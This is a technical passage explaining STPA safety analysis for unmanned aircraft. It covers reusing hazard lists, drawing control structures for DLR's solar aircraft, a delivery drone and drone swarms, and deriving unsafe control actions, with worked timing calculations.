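In the chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that a new or updated safety analysis is necessary when the system or its environment changes, or when engineers reuse components in a different system. She observes that safe designs often become unsafe because a later change violates an assumption of the original hazard analysis. Engineers may then spend a lot of money repeating work because nobody recorded it or can find it.

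Her remedy is to keep the assumptions and the reasons for design decisions in the system specification instead of a separate safety file. One level of what she calls an intent specification holds the system's goals, accident definitions, hazards and assumptions about the environment, with links to the design decisions that depend on them. An engineer who changes the permitted altitude, for example, could follow the links from the old limit to everything that relied on it. A text editor that supports hyperlinks is enough for this.

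Montes proposes something similar for a product that passes from designers to testers and then to users. The designers hand over their control structure and STPA results along with the aircraft. The testers mark whatever exists only for the test, and check whether their losses and hazards differ from those on the designers' list. In his diagram of Have Raider, one colour marks the test equipment and the two pilots on board the wingman, because the operational aircraft would have neither. This simple marking helps with reuse because it shows the next team which parts of the analysis to reconsider first.

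Some assumptions remain open even after testing. Montes notes that test pilots learn to imitate less experienced pilots when they judge how an aircraft handles, but it is hard to find other tasks in which experts can train to behave like novices. A test therefore cannot fully confirm how ordinary crews will supervise an autonomous aircraft. His worked example covers only the test stage, so it does not show that the whole handover works in practice.

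### H4 when nobody is on board

H4, the hazard of an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, mentions a safety pilot. If the Have Leash software moves to an aircraft with no one on board, H4 no longer needs the words about the pilot but still needs the structural limits. Several other things change as well.

The limit itself may or may not rise. While a pilot is on board, the highest permissible load is

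n_max = min(n_pilot, n_airframe, n_component),

where each n is a load factor, measured in multiples of the aircraft's normal weight (g). Imagine that the pilot can tolerate 7 g, the airframe 9 g and a sensor pod 6 g. Removing the pilot changes nothing, because the pod already sets the limit. If the pod could withstand 8 g, the limit would rise from 7 g to 8 g, and the run-time assurance could turn the aircraft more sharply to avoid a collision. The engineers would then have to recalculate how early it needs to intervene. (These figures are invented, and real limits also depend on how long a load lasts and how quickly it builds up.)

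The link to A1 (death or injury) is still needed because an overstressed aircraft can shed parts or crash, which may harm people on the ground or in the lead aircraft.

The priority between constraints also changes. The Have Leash constraint for H4 prohibits excessively aggressive manoeuvres without exception. But an unmanned wingman might be able to avoid the crewed lead only by turning hard enough to damage its own wing. Death ranks above the loss of an aircraft, so the wingman should make that turn unless its wreckage would be likely to hit the lead. If the wingman had two people on board, the same turn would endanger one crew to protect another. The new constraint could read "The wingman must stay within its structural limits unless exceeding them is the only way to prevent a more serious loss." The phrase "excessively aggressive" should also be replaced because, like "unsafe" in a hazard,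 it leaves the reader to decide where the limit is.

Removing the pilot affects much more of the analysis than this. In Have Leash the safety pilot also backs up the collision avoidance and the limits on the flight area, takes over when other traffic appears, and monitors conditions that are desirable but not strictly enforced. One of these is that the wingman, when within 500 feet of the lead, should fly no higher than the lead so that the safety pilot can keep it in sight. That reason doesn't apply to an unmanned aircraft, although a camera might need a similar rule. Scenario 12 also changes, because high acceleration can't make a remote pilot lose consciousness, though the pilot can still be distracted or overloaded.

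Thomas (2024) describes safeguards for such a case, in which trained agents flew the XQ-58A, an unmanned jet, in July 2023. Engineers trained the agents to stay within limits, and an agent disables itself if the aircraft exceeds them. A remote pilot can also disable the agent at any time. This resembles the safety pilot's override, but it works only if the command reaches the aircraft and another controller on board is ready to fly it. If either condition fails, the result could be H1, H2 or H3, none of which mentions a pilot. Searching the old list for the word "pilot" would find only some of the entries that need attention.

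### Checking an inherited list

1. Decide the new system's boundary, mission and phases of flight before opening the old list. Otherwise the old scope tends to become the new one.
2. Beside each loss and hazard, write where it came from and why the earlier team included it. If nobody knows the reason, treat the entry as a candidate and apply the three tests for a hazard.
3. Ask the present stakeholders to confirm the losses and rank them again.
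4. For each hazard, set new distances and limits, and ask who or what is now exposed. Work out the links to losses again from the worst case, then rewrite the constraint.
5. List the earlier project's operating assumptions. For each one, ask whether it is still true and who or what makes it true. If it no longer holds, find the hazards and causes that it had kept off the list.
6. Look for omissions by comparing the list with a general one for aircraft and by going through every phase of flight. Put inherited worries through the Have Leash filter, and follow up every "no".
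7. Derive the unsafe control actions again from the new control structure. Only then compare them with the old ones, to see whether the earlier team thought of something that the new team missed.
8. Record the changes and the assumptions behind them where designers will see them, and name the kinds of change that will require another check.

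## Drawing the control structure of an unmanned aircraft

A constraint such as "the drone in flight must always have enough energy to reach a landing place clear of people" has no effect until some person or machine is responsible for enforcing it. In the second step of STPA, analysts decide who or what will enforce each constraint, which commands that controller can give, and what information it needs in order to give them at the right time. They record these decisions in a diagram called the control structure. In the third step, they examine the diagram command by command, so they are unlikely to consider a command they forgot to draw.

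### Responsibilities first, arrows second

The first version can have very few boxes. Thomas draws aviation as four levels, with air traffic control at the top, then the flight crew, the automated controllers and the physical processes of the aircraft. Each controller sits above whatever it can command, so downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Seniority in the organisation does not affect position, so a newly qualified remote pilot belongs above the autopilot, and a chief engineer who gives no orders during a flight does not appear in a diagram of that flight.

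Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, explains how to add detail to a control structure, using the example of an airliner's wheel brakes from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts give each controller responsibilities that together enforce the system-level constraints. A single constraint may need several controllers. The analysts then use the responsibilities to identify commands. For example, if the crew must decide how to brake, it needs a way to select automatic or manual braking. Finally, the analysts ask what information each controller needs to do its job and which feedback would provide it. The result for the computer that controls the brakes is as follows.

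| Responsibility | What the computer must be able to tell | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew asks | Whether the crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and an inertial unit, which measures motion |
| Brake automatically after landing or a rejected take-off | Whether the aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the take-off | Weight on wheels and throttle lever angle |

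The middle column lists the contents of the process model. An analyst who goes straight from responsibilities to sensors will tend to list the sensors that the aircraft already has. Filling in the middle column first can reveal that no sensor supplies what the controller needs. The table does not show whether the feedback is reliable, so analysts look for errors in it in the fourth step. At Columbia, for example, the Learjet's electronics acted on a false signal of the same kind as the weight-on-wheels signal in the last row.

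The team can then draw the control structure inside each box. *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2024) suggests asking what information the operator needs to perform the function, where it comes from, what action results, who or what receives that action, and what other information could influence it. The paper's example is a car with automatic routing, but the last question is just as useful for a drone. For instance, a remote pilot may divert a flight because of a weather map on a personal phone, a source the team left out of the diagram.

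Stoll recommends stopping at a level of detail where the engineers are sure they can treat every box as a black box that interacts only through the arrows already drawn. This is sensible but hard to apply, because engineers can be sure and still have missed an interaction. Showing the diagram to the specialists responsible for each part is probably the best check.

### Mistakes that make the diagram less useful

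A presentation on STPA from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes the control structure as a model of functions, distinct from architectural, physical and logical diagrams. The most common temptation is to draw the wiring instead. If a drone has two radios for the same "return" command, the control structure needs only one arrow. Analysts consider the radios later, when they ask why the command might not arrive. If one cable carries commands from two controllers with different authority, the diagram must show those commands separately.

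The engineers of the aircraft in Stoll's study had a breakdown of the system that listed individual antennas, battery cells and even the chairs and computer mice in the ground station. Stoll points out that readers can work out the system's behaviour from such a breakdown only if they already understand how the parts interact. The breakdown does not show, for example, who may end a flight.

Another mistake is to leave out the feedback, or to draw it as a single upward arrow labelled "status", which may hide the fact that an item the controller needs is missing. Analysts should name the items (position, charge, current mode) even if they do not yet know which sensor will supply them. An arrow means only that a mechanism is supposed to exist, so an analyst should not assume that a command arrives or that the aircraft obeys it.

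It can be unclear whether an arrow is a command or feedback. Stoll treats a message as a command if it contains a decision. An engineer who reports the aircraft's health is giving feedback, because someone else decides whether it may fly. A test range that gives clearance to start has made a decision, so clearance is a control action. Leveson and Thomas consider mislabeling an arrow mostly harmless, because a missing or late message that does not come up in the third step will come up in the fourth. This is true only if the analyst completes the fourth step for every controller, and many published studies, including Stoll's, do not.

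Analysts might also omit a controller because it has no responsibilities in a particular phase of flight. If it can still act during that phase, it should stay in the diagram, and the design must ensure that it gives no commands.

People can also give orders that no designer intended. In Stoll's example, a pilot tells the driver of a launch vehicle to accelerate harder. The diagram has no arrow for this order, so an analyst going through the arrows will miss it. Stoll looks for such orders in the fourth step by asking what could lead the driver to accelerate too much.

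### DLR's solar-powered aircraft

Stoll studied the High Altitude Platform (HAP), an unmanned aircraft that DLR, the German Aerospace Center, was designing. It was to fly at altitudes of 15 to 20 km for at least 90 days, carrying up to 5 kg of payload. It has no landing gear. It takes off from the top of a moving start vehicle and lands on its belly after folding its two rotors out of the way.

The six losses are harm to people, damage to the aircraft, damage to the start vehicle, damage to other objects, failure of the mission, and loss of sensitive information. The last, unusually, means that parts of the aircraft end up in the hands of a third party. The eight hazards largely resemble Leveson and Thomas's general list for aircraft, but also include leaving the designated airspace and being unable to fulfil the mission. Stoll refined the hazards with a focus on start and landing, a representative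 part of the system for trying out STPA.

| Controller | Main commands during start and landing | Main information received |
|---|---|---|
| Test Range Control (outside the system boundary) | Clearance to start or land | Clearance requests; positions of the aircraft and start vehicle |
| Flight Director | Start and landing commands to the Remote Pilot; termination of the flight | Clearance, passed on by the Remote Pilot; health warnings |
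| Remote Pilot | Start, landing, abort and collision avoidance commands to the Safety Pilot; choice of control mode | Clearance and warnings; data from the aircraft; acknowledgements |
| Safety Pilot | Attitude, acceleration and rotor folding; start, abort and collision avoidance commands to the driver | Direct sight of the aircraft and start vehicle; speed reported by the driver |
| Start Vehicle Driver | Acceleration and steering of the start vehicle | Commands from the Safety Pilot; speed, and what the driver sees and feels |

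A Flight Test Engineer also monitors the aircraft's health but, by Stoll's test, gives only feedback. The onboard automated controller flies the aircraft at altitude, following either waypoints or flight parameters that the Remote Pilot sends. During start and landing, the controller is in "Safety Mode" and must not interfere while the Safety Pilot flies the aircraft by remote control.

Stoll wrote 34 responsibilities for these people, checked them against the refined constraints, and found that no one was responsible for enforcing several of the constraints. One requires someone to monitor whether the aircraft is accelerating enough to stay in its airspace and, if the risk becomes too high, to start an avoidance manoeuvre or terminate the flight. Only the Flight Director can terminate it, and the design did not specify who would do the monitoring or with what feedback. The Safety Pilot watches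 the aircraft, but the Safety Pilot's messages to the Remote Pilot include only acknowledgements and the handover of control, not a request to terminate. If the aircraft began to drift away, the Safety Pilot would be best placed to see it but would have to improvise a message to the Flight Director.

Stoll raised a similar question about structural limits. The Safety Pilot must not manoeuvre so hard that the aircraft breaks, but can judge the loads only by eye. This is a serious omission because an aircraft meant to stay up for three months on solar power has to be light. Stoll also noticed that the Safety Pilot needs a remote control and a voice radio at the same time. If flying takes both hands, the pilot may not be able to operate the radio. Engineers can find this kind of problem with a sketch of one person's incoming and outgoing arrows, long before they build the equipment.

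Stoll modelled the human operators with an extension of STPA that Megan France developed from a proposal by Thomas. It divides a human controller into three parts: how the person selects a control action, what the person believes, and how the person updates those beliefs. The beliefs form the mental model, the human equivalent of a process model. They cover both states, such as which mode the automated controller is in, and behaviours, such as what it does in that mode. Stoll listed the Safety Pilot's possible beliefs about the aircraft, the other controllers, the runway, the airspace and the pilot's own role.

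The distinction between states and behaviours helps separate two reasons why the Safety Pilot might fail to control the aircraft's attitude before take-off. The pilot may not realise that the controller is in Safety Mode, which is an error about its state. Or the pilot may know the mode but think that the software keeps the aircraft level in it, which is an error about its behaviour. Stoll proposes training for both. A mode indicator on the remote control would address the first error more directly. Renaming the mode would help with the second, because "Safety Mode" sounds like a mode in which the software protects the aircraft.

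The study is limited because the design was still changing, not all stakeholders had agreed to the losses, and Stoll carried only the Safety Pilot's attitude command through to the fourth step. The open questions are useful to the designers, but they do not show how much safer the aircraft would become. Stoll also concludes that the usual certification process, based on the ARP4754A guideline, leaves an unacceptable risk. The thesis compares the two approaches in theory but applies only STPA to the HAP, so it gives no direct evidence that the usual process would have missed these problems.

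### The delivery drone

The invented delivery drone from the first step needs four controllers. The traffic management service is at the top, although it is outside the company's boundary. The remote pilot, the onboard autonomy and the flight controller (the software that keeps the drone stable) are below it. The drone's motors, airframe and parcel latch are the controlled process.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Commands | Feedback and other information |
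|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic management | T-1: Keep the routes of different operators apart [SC-1] | Approve or refuse a route; close an area | Requested routes; the drone's position |
| Remote pilot | P-1: Send the drone out only with a suitable route and enough energy for the route, wind and reserve [SC-4, SC-6]<br>P-2: Intervene if the autonomy does not keep its distance [SC-1, SC-2] | Take off; change route; hold; return; land | Orders from traffic management; forecast; the drone's position, charge, mode and planned path |
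| Onboard autonomy | A-1: Follow the route and avoid aircraft and obstacles [SC-1, SC-2, SC-6]<br>A-2: Turn back or divert while the drone can still reach a landing place clear of people [SC-4]<br>A-3: Release the parcel only over a clear delivery area [SC-5]<br>A-4: If no clear landing place is within reach, come down where the fewest people are in danger [SC-7] | Target speed, heading and height; release the parcel | The pilot's commands; position; charge; wind estimate; nearby aircraft and obstacles; camera view of the ground below; stored list of landing places |
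| Flight controller | F-1: Keep the drone stable and follow the targets [SC-3] | Motor speeds | Attitude, rotation and motor speeds |

Every constraint here has at least one owner, and every controller has commands and receives feedback, so the check that exposed the unowned constraint at DLR would find nothing. A gap appears when the analyst takes A-2 and asks what the autonomy must be able to determine.

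| What the autonomy must be able to tell for A-2 | Source |
|---|---|
| How much energy is left | Battery charge |
| How much energy it takes to reach each landing place | Position, wind estimate and stored list |
| Whether each landing place is clear of people | None until the drone is overhead |

Suppose one landing place is a car park that was empty when the company drew up the list. In the afternoon a street market fills it. The drone meets a headwind, calculates correctly that it can still reach the car park, and flies past the last point from which it could have returned to the depot. When it arrives, the camera shows a crowd. The drone now has too little energy to reach a landing place clear of people (H-4), although nothing has broken and the software has followed its rules.

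The company could install cameras at the landing places and have the pilot regularly send the drone confirmation that the places are clear. These would be new control actions or feedback. A confirmation goes out of date, and it cannot arrive if the link is down, so the autonomy would have to treat a place as occupied once the last confirmation is more than a few minutes old. A simpler solution is to use only places that the company can keep clear, such as fenced roofs. The drone would then need less information, but the company would have a new responsibility to keep people off the roofs.

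### One operator and several aircraft

If the company gave its pilot ten drones to look after, the diagram would need more than ten copies of the same column of boxes. The pilot could not attend to every flight in detail, and someone or something would have to divide the work among the drones.

Johnson and colleagues analysed a system in which one operator supervises several aircraft through software. They cite early studies in which one operator could control only four or five vehicles but supervise about twelve. In their control structure, the operator gives the mission's intent to a software fleet controller, which sends the operator a proposed plan for all the aircraft. The operator approves or denies the plan. The fleet controller then sends tasks to the aircraft, where flight controllers carry them out. Health and status reports travel back up the structure.

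The operator's main command is now "approve", which does not move any aircraft directly but can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Johnson and colleagues describe a plan that becomes urgent after it reaches the operator because the situation changes. The operator may approve it too late unless the system gives an alert. In another scenario, the fleet controller revises its proposal so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version and never approves one. In a third, a plan is good when approved but no longer suits the mission when the aircraft carry it out. The fleet controller may have planned competently in the first two cases, where the trouble comes from the different speeds at which the software and the person work.

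The full analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One recommendation is to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent. The questions include which controller must check that a plan is still appropriate between approval and execution, and which one monitors the completed tasks. These questions concern missing responsibilities, much like those Stoll found at DLR.

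Another omission is that none of the eight responsibilities in the published diagram mentions separation between aircraft, even though loss of separation is one of the hazards. The fleet controller has to coordinate the aircraft "to be consistent with mission objectives", which may be meant to include separation but would be too vague in a real project. Two aircraft could each follow a plan consistent with the mission and still meet at a crossing point, so someone would have to assign the job of keeping them apart.

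The study uses an abstract model so that its results can apply to many systems, but this means it can't show whether a particular design already deals with a scenario. The count of 130 scenarios depends on how finely the analysts divide them, and is a poor measure of how many serious problems they found. Johnson (2022), in *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, a thesis on the same subject, presents the recommendations as help for the early stages of design, which is reasonable for work at this level of abstraction.

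### Controllers that depend on each other

Many unmanned aircraft do not quite fit a strict hierarchy, in which the higher controller's command prevails. Their controllers may share a process, take turns, or control separate aircraft that can collide. Each controller can then give a command that is safe by itself but dangerous in combination with another. For example, two drones on a collision course may still collide if both climb to avoid each other. Commands can also conflict within one drone, if the pilot orders it to descend to avoid a helicopter while the autonomy makes it climb over a crane.

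An analyst using ordinary STPA can find such cases by including the other controller's command in the context of an unsafe control action, but only if the analyst thinks of the combination. In STPA-Coordination, an extension that Kip Johnson set out in a 2017 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the analyst examines the relationship between the controllers directly, using nine elements of coordination that include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. For the drone near the crane, an analyst would ask whose command takes priority, whether the pilot can see that the autonomy is about to climb, and whether both have information about the helicopter and the crane.

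In teams of piloted and unmanned aircraft, such as those Robertson studied, the lead pilot is above the wingman in the control structure, but the lead aircraft is also an object that the wingman must not hit. A sudden turn by the lead can therefore create a hazard even when no command passes between them. The diagram needs to show the wingman receiving both the lead's orders and information about the lead's position and likely next manoeuvre. It also needs to show the lead pilot receiving the wingman's intentions, because the pilot cannot plan a turn safely without some idea of what the wingman will do.

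Robertson was concerned with security as well as safety. Information in such a team crosses several networks, so an enemy could interfere with the messages that the two aircraft use to coordinate, which the diagram shows as arrows. These teams had seen little operational use when Robertson wrote in 2019, so analysts had few real missions they could use to check whether the arrows matched what pilots and wingmen would do.

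In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied STPA-Coordination to Valkyrie, a drone-swarm programme at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They drew on actual flights with several drones, observed during a five-day certification course. Operators spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days on flight exercises, managing up to three drones.

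The control structure has a mission operator, who assigns tasks and monitors what the drones find, and a vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. The drones have autonomy for tasks such as collision avoidance and tracking, and fallback software for situations such as a lost link. An instructor can change the scenario. The two operators swap roles during the course, so each person's responsibilities and authority change.

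Stensrud and colleagues also drew the work as a network whose nodes are functions and whose connections are commands, information or coordination. One connection is the vehicle operator's warning to the mission operator that a drone's battery is low. This warning shows why matching feedback to responsibilities is harder when people divide the work. The vehicle operator is responsible for the battery, but the mission operator decides how long the drone keeps tracking a vehicle. If the warning does not get through, the drone may run out of energy even though both operators do their jobs properly. A network shows such dependencies well, but analysts must label the connections to distinguish orders from information.

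In the exercises, operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly when changing roles, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" could overwhelm operators when several drones were flying. Operators were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue a task. The remedies include showing task status and each person's authority on the interface, filtering alerts, and practising role changes in the simulator.

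A role change requires an exchange of messages. McDermott and Folds note that controllers transferring authority may have to communicate their intent, rules, plans, capabilities and limitations. DLR's procedure covers at least the transfer itself, in which the Safety Pilot gives back control and the Remote Pilot confirms having taken it. An analyst can put both messages in the control structure and check what happens if either is missing. For Valkyrie, the exchange would also have to include unfinished tasks, because the new mission operator takes over drones that are already carrying them out.

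Stensrud and colleagues report problems in all nine elements but do not say how many unsafe control actions or scenarios they found. Their detailed analysis covers one session on 1 February 2024, flown in poor visibility under low cloud after gusts had interrupted another session the same day. They state that the resulting constraints and training directly improved the operators' coordination, but give no before-and-after measurements. The observations are good evidence that these misunderstandings occur with a small number of drones, but do not show how often, or whether an experienced instructor would have found the same problems without the nine elements.

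## Deriving the unsafe control actions

The delivery drone's control structure contains 12 commands, counting "approve or refuse a route" as one. Each has a legitimate use but can do harm at the wrong moment. For example, "land" is a sensible command over an empty roof but a dangerous one over a motorway. In the third step of STPA, analysts go through these commands to list the unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are those that lead to a hazard in a stated context and worst-case environment. The context is essential because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe.

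### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, illustrated here with the delivery drone:

1. Not provided: the autonomy does not command a new heading when a crane is in the drone's path.
2. Provided: the autonomy releases the parcel above a crowded pavement.
3. Too early, too late or out of order: the remote pilot orders take-off before traffic management has approved the route.
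4. Stopped too soon or applied too long: the flight controller keeps the motors at climb power after the drone has reached its assigned height.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. If an airliner's brake computer commands braking with a continuous "brake" signal, it can stop the signal too soon. If it instead sends separate "start braking" and "stop braking" messages, neither has a duration, and the same mistake appears as a "stop braking" message sent too early. Analysts find the problem either way, provided both messages are on their list.

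If a command includes a quantity, analysts also ask whether the quantity could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For example, the computer may correctly command braking after landing, but command too little, or more on one side than the other, which turns the aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits at least one of them. An analyst can still fill in all four columns and miss some unsafe control actions, because each column can hold any number of contexts and the analyst has to think of them.

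The types can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted, 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320 and had trouble separating wrong timing from wrong duration. They filed lowering the landing gear too late under "not provided", since the outcome is effectively the same as not lowering it. They decided that documenting the problem mattered more than choosing its category, unless the category would change the remedy. Treating "too late" as "not provided" works for landing gear, but sending some commands late, such as the delivery drone's return command, can be worse than not sending them.

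### Writing the statement

A well-formed statement has five parts:

| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The autonomy | provides | the release command | while a person is below the drone | [H-5] |

The parts can go in a different order if that reads better, but none should be missing. Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes in particular, both about the context.

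One mistake is to write the outcome instead of the context, as in "The autonomy releases the parcel, which injures a pedestrian." A programmer cannot turn this into a rule because, unlike the statement in the table, it does not describe the situation in which the autonomy should have kept the parcel.

Another mistake is to write what the controller believes instead of what is true: "The remote pilot does not order the drone to hold because the pilot thinks the helicopter has left." The corrected version is "The remote pilot does not provide the hold command when a helicopter is about to cross the drone's path [H-1]." The pilot's belief is one possible cause, so it belongs in the fourth step. If analysts leave it in the statement, they may overlook other causes, such as a distracted pilot or a frozen console.

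"Too early" and "too late" also need a context. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a visiting vehicle "too early". He rewrites this as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which engineers can design the system to prevent.

Some of the statements about the model A320 could be clearer. In one, the ground station provides "unexpected control stick input during ground crew operations", and the linked hazard is exposure to high electrical power, radio-frequency radiation or moving propellers. "Unexpected" describes what the ground crew think. A stick also normally moves the control surfaces, which the hazard omits. A better context would be "while someone is within reach of a control surface", and the hazard would need to include moving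 surfaces. Leveson and Thomas recommend this kind of correction, since the hazard list may be incomplete when a UCA matches none of the hazards.

Another statement from the same analysis, that disabling the autopilot is unsafe if the throttle lever has moved while the automatic system was flying, has a very good context. Someone changing seats could knock the lever without noticing, because it has no effect until the pilot takes over. The Predator at Nogales lost its engine in much the same way.

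Leveson and Thomas would keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard should prevent the harm, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The delivery drone's autonomy is supposed to turn it back when energy runs low, but the pilot's failure to order a return is still a UCA. McCafferty and Bumgardner, by contrast, removed any UCA whose context depended on several failures or on another UCA, which left 73 UCAs from 33 control actions. For example, they removed the failure to switch on the guidance computer before giving it control, because they reasoned that this would require wrong procedures, poor communication and an operator with hands off the controls. But those are causes and failed safeguards, whereas the UCA itself describes a single omission. Removing it mattered little because the linked hazard was only a failure to collect data. On another project, the same rule could remove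 a rare but fatal combination.

### Context tables

The four types of unsafe control action prompt analysts to consider delays and omissions, but do not specify which circumstances to examine. Thomas's dissertation presents a systematic way to find these circumstances and demonstrates it on a train door controller. The hazards in this example are that the doors close on someone, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency.

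The analyst begins with one command, such as "open the doors", and asks what the controller would need to know to avoid each hazard. The answers become variables: whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether someone is in the doorway, and whether there is an emergency. The analyst then lists the combinations of values in a table, one per row, and judges whether the command would be hazardous in that context if given at any time, too early, or too late. A second table covers withholding the command.

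The main benefit is that the analyst has to consider combinations of conditions. Most people would think of a moving train and of a fire, but perhaps not of a fire on a moving train. Opening the doors then could injure passengers, but keeping them closed could trap passengers with the fire. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next carriage and having the train brake automatically.

The analysts' work grows quickly as they add context variables. For the delivery drone, 12 commands and four types of unsafe control action give a table of 48 cells, which a small team could fill in within a few meetings. Five context variables with two values each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the 12 commands need 12 × 32 = 384 rows. If the analysts judge each row four times (provided at any time, too early, too late and not provided), they make 1,536 judgements. A sixth two-valued variable would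 double that number.

Analysts can reduce the work in several ways:

- They merge rows that differ only in something irrelevant. Thomas's table for not opening the train doors has 16 possible contexts but only six rows. One row covers all eight contexts in which the train is moving.
- They use broad variables. The door controller needs to know that passengers must leave, but the table does not have to distinguish smoke from toxic gas.
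- They divide a continuous quantity only where the hazard changes. For the doors, "stopped" and "moving" are enough, and the exact speed does not matter. The values must cover every possibility, however, and "open" and "closed" omit a door that is partly open.
- They write rules and let software fill in the rows. In Thomas's nuclear power example, one rule says that closing a particular steam valve risks overheating the reactor whenever the other cooling systems are inadequate. This fills in that hazard for half of a 16-row table. The software can also report rows that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other.

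Analysts also need to record why they judged a context harmless, because a merged row is hard to check without the reason. Ranking the remaining UCAs is a separate task.

Thomas reports that the approach led to safety requirements for spacecraft and air transport that were never considered during normal development. He does not say how many of these requirements would have been found without the tables. He also acknowledges that the method depends on the user's ability to identify the relevant variables. For the Predator, analysts could have filled in every row of a table for "switch consoles" and still missed the accident if the table left out the position of the lever.

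### A small table for the return command

Suppose the delivery drone is on its way to a customer and has just enough energy to get back to base. The two variables that matter most now are whether it can reach another landing place clear of people and whether another aircraft is blocking its route home.

| Other clear landing place within reach? | Route home | Hazards if the pilot commands a return | Hazards if the pilot does not |
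|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clear | H-6 | None |
| Yes | Blocked | H-1, H-6 | None |
| No | Clear | H-6 | H-4 |
| No | Blocked | H-1, H-6 | H-4 |

H-6, the failed delivery, appears in every row because a drone that turns back does not deliver its parcel. If the route home is clear and there is no other landing place, turning back and not turning back both lead to a hazard. The ranking of losses favors turning back, because a failed delivery costs the company some money, while running out of energy over a town (H-4) could kill someone.

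If another aircraft blocks the only way home, the ranking does not help, because both a collision and a drone without power can be fatal. Thomas's dissertation includes a formal test for such conflicts. Let P(x) mean that providing the command in context x leads to a hazard, and N(x) that not providing it does. A safe controller must satisfy

P(x) ⇒ do not provide the command, and N(x) ⇒ provide the command.

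If P(x) and N(x) are both true, no controller can satisfy both conditions, so the designers have to change something else. For example, the company could prohibit the drone from flying so far out that it has no energy left for a detour.

### How late is too late?

To make "The remote pilot commands a return too late" a usable statement, the analyst needs to work out when the command stops being safe. The following figures are illustrative.

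The drone is 3 km from base and flying away at an airspeed of 15 m/s with a tailwind of 5 m/s, so its ground speed is 20 m/s. On the way back, the tailwind would become a headwind and cut the ground speed to 10 m/s. Returning now would take 3,000 / 10 = 300 seconds. The battery will last another 330 seconds, and no other clear landing place is within reach.

If the pilot waits t seconds, the drone flies another 20t metres away. The return then takes

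(3,000 + 20t) / 10 = 300 + 2t seconds,

and the battery has 330 − t seconds left. The drone can get back only if

300 + 2t ≤ 330 − t, which gives t ≤ 10.

The pilot therefore has ten seconds. Each second of delay uses up three seconds of the 30-second margin, one because the battery drains and two because the return takes longer.

For a distance d, airspeed v, tailwind w and remaining battery time b, with v greater than w, the longest safe delay is

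t_max = ((v − w)b − d) / 2v.

With no wind, the same drone would have 65 seconds. The pilot in the control structure receives a weather forecast, while only the autonomy has an estimate of the actual wind. A pilot who trusted a forecast of calm air could therefore order the return 50 seconds too late and think there were still five seconds to spare. According to Thomas, a controller's process model must contain every variable in the contexts of its UCAs. The company could meet this condition by having the autonomy send the pilot a countdown to the last safe moment.

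The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn and land, and any delay on the radio link. It also assumes the company is willing to land the drone with an empty battery. If the company required a 30-second reserve, the pilot would have to order the return immediately.

### All four types, with their constraints

Leveson and Thomas invert each UCA to get a constraint on its controller, much as analysts invert a hazard to get a system-level constraint. The constraints for the return command are as follows.

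| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the remote pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The remote pilot does not provide the return command when the base is the only clear landing place within reach and is about to go out of reach [H-4] | C-1: Must provide the return command in that context |
| Provided | UCA-2: The remote pilot provides the return command when another aircraft is in the way of the route home [H-1] | C-2: Must not provide the return command while another aircraft is in the way |
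| Provided | UCA-3: The remote pilot provides the return command when the drone cannot reach the base but can reach another clear landing place [H-4] | C-3: Must not provide the return command in that context |
| Too early | UCA-4: The remote pilot provides the return command before the drone has finished releasing its parcel [H-5, H-6] | C-4: Must not provide the return command until the release is complete |
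| Too late | UCA-5: The remote pilot provides the return command more than t_max seconds after the drone's position, wind and battery were measured, when no other clear landing place is within reach [H-4] | C-5: Must provide the return command within t_max seconds |
| Out of order | UCA-6: The remote pilot provides the return command before changing a route home that crosses a newly closed area [H-1] | C-6: Must change the route before providing the return command |
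| Stopped too soon | UCA-7: The remote pilot stops providing the return command before the drone reaches base, when it has no energy to spare [H-4] | C-7: Must keep providing the return command until the drone reaches base |
| Applied too long | UCA-8: The remote pilot continues to provide the return command after people have entered the landing area at the base [H-2] | C-8: Must stop providing the return command when people enter the landing area |

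UCA-7 and UCA-8 apply only if the pilot has to keep a return switch on throughout the flight home. If one press of a button starts the return, the command has no duration, and the analyst would find the same problems under other commands, for example when the pilot orders the drone to hold while it is returning with no energy to spare.

UCA-5 also shows why a late return command differs from a missing one. A command given after t_max sends the drone back over the town until its battery runs out. Without the command, the autonomy might use the remaining energy to come down where the fewest people are in danger, as SC-7 requires. If the analysts filed the late command under "not provided", they could easily conclude that the pilot should always order a return, however late.

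Inverting the statements one at a time can also produce constraints that conflict. C-1 and C-2 cannot both hold when another aircraft blocks the only way home, as the small context table showed. C-7 and C-8 conflict if people enter the landing area while a drone without spare energy is approaching. The company could resolve this by fencing off the landing area.

### Continuous commands

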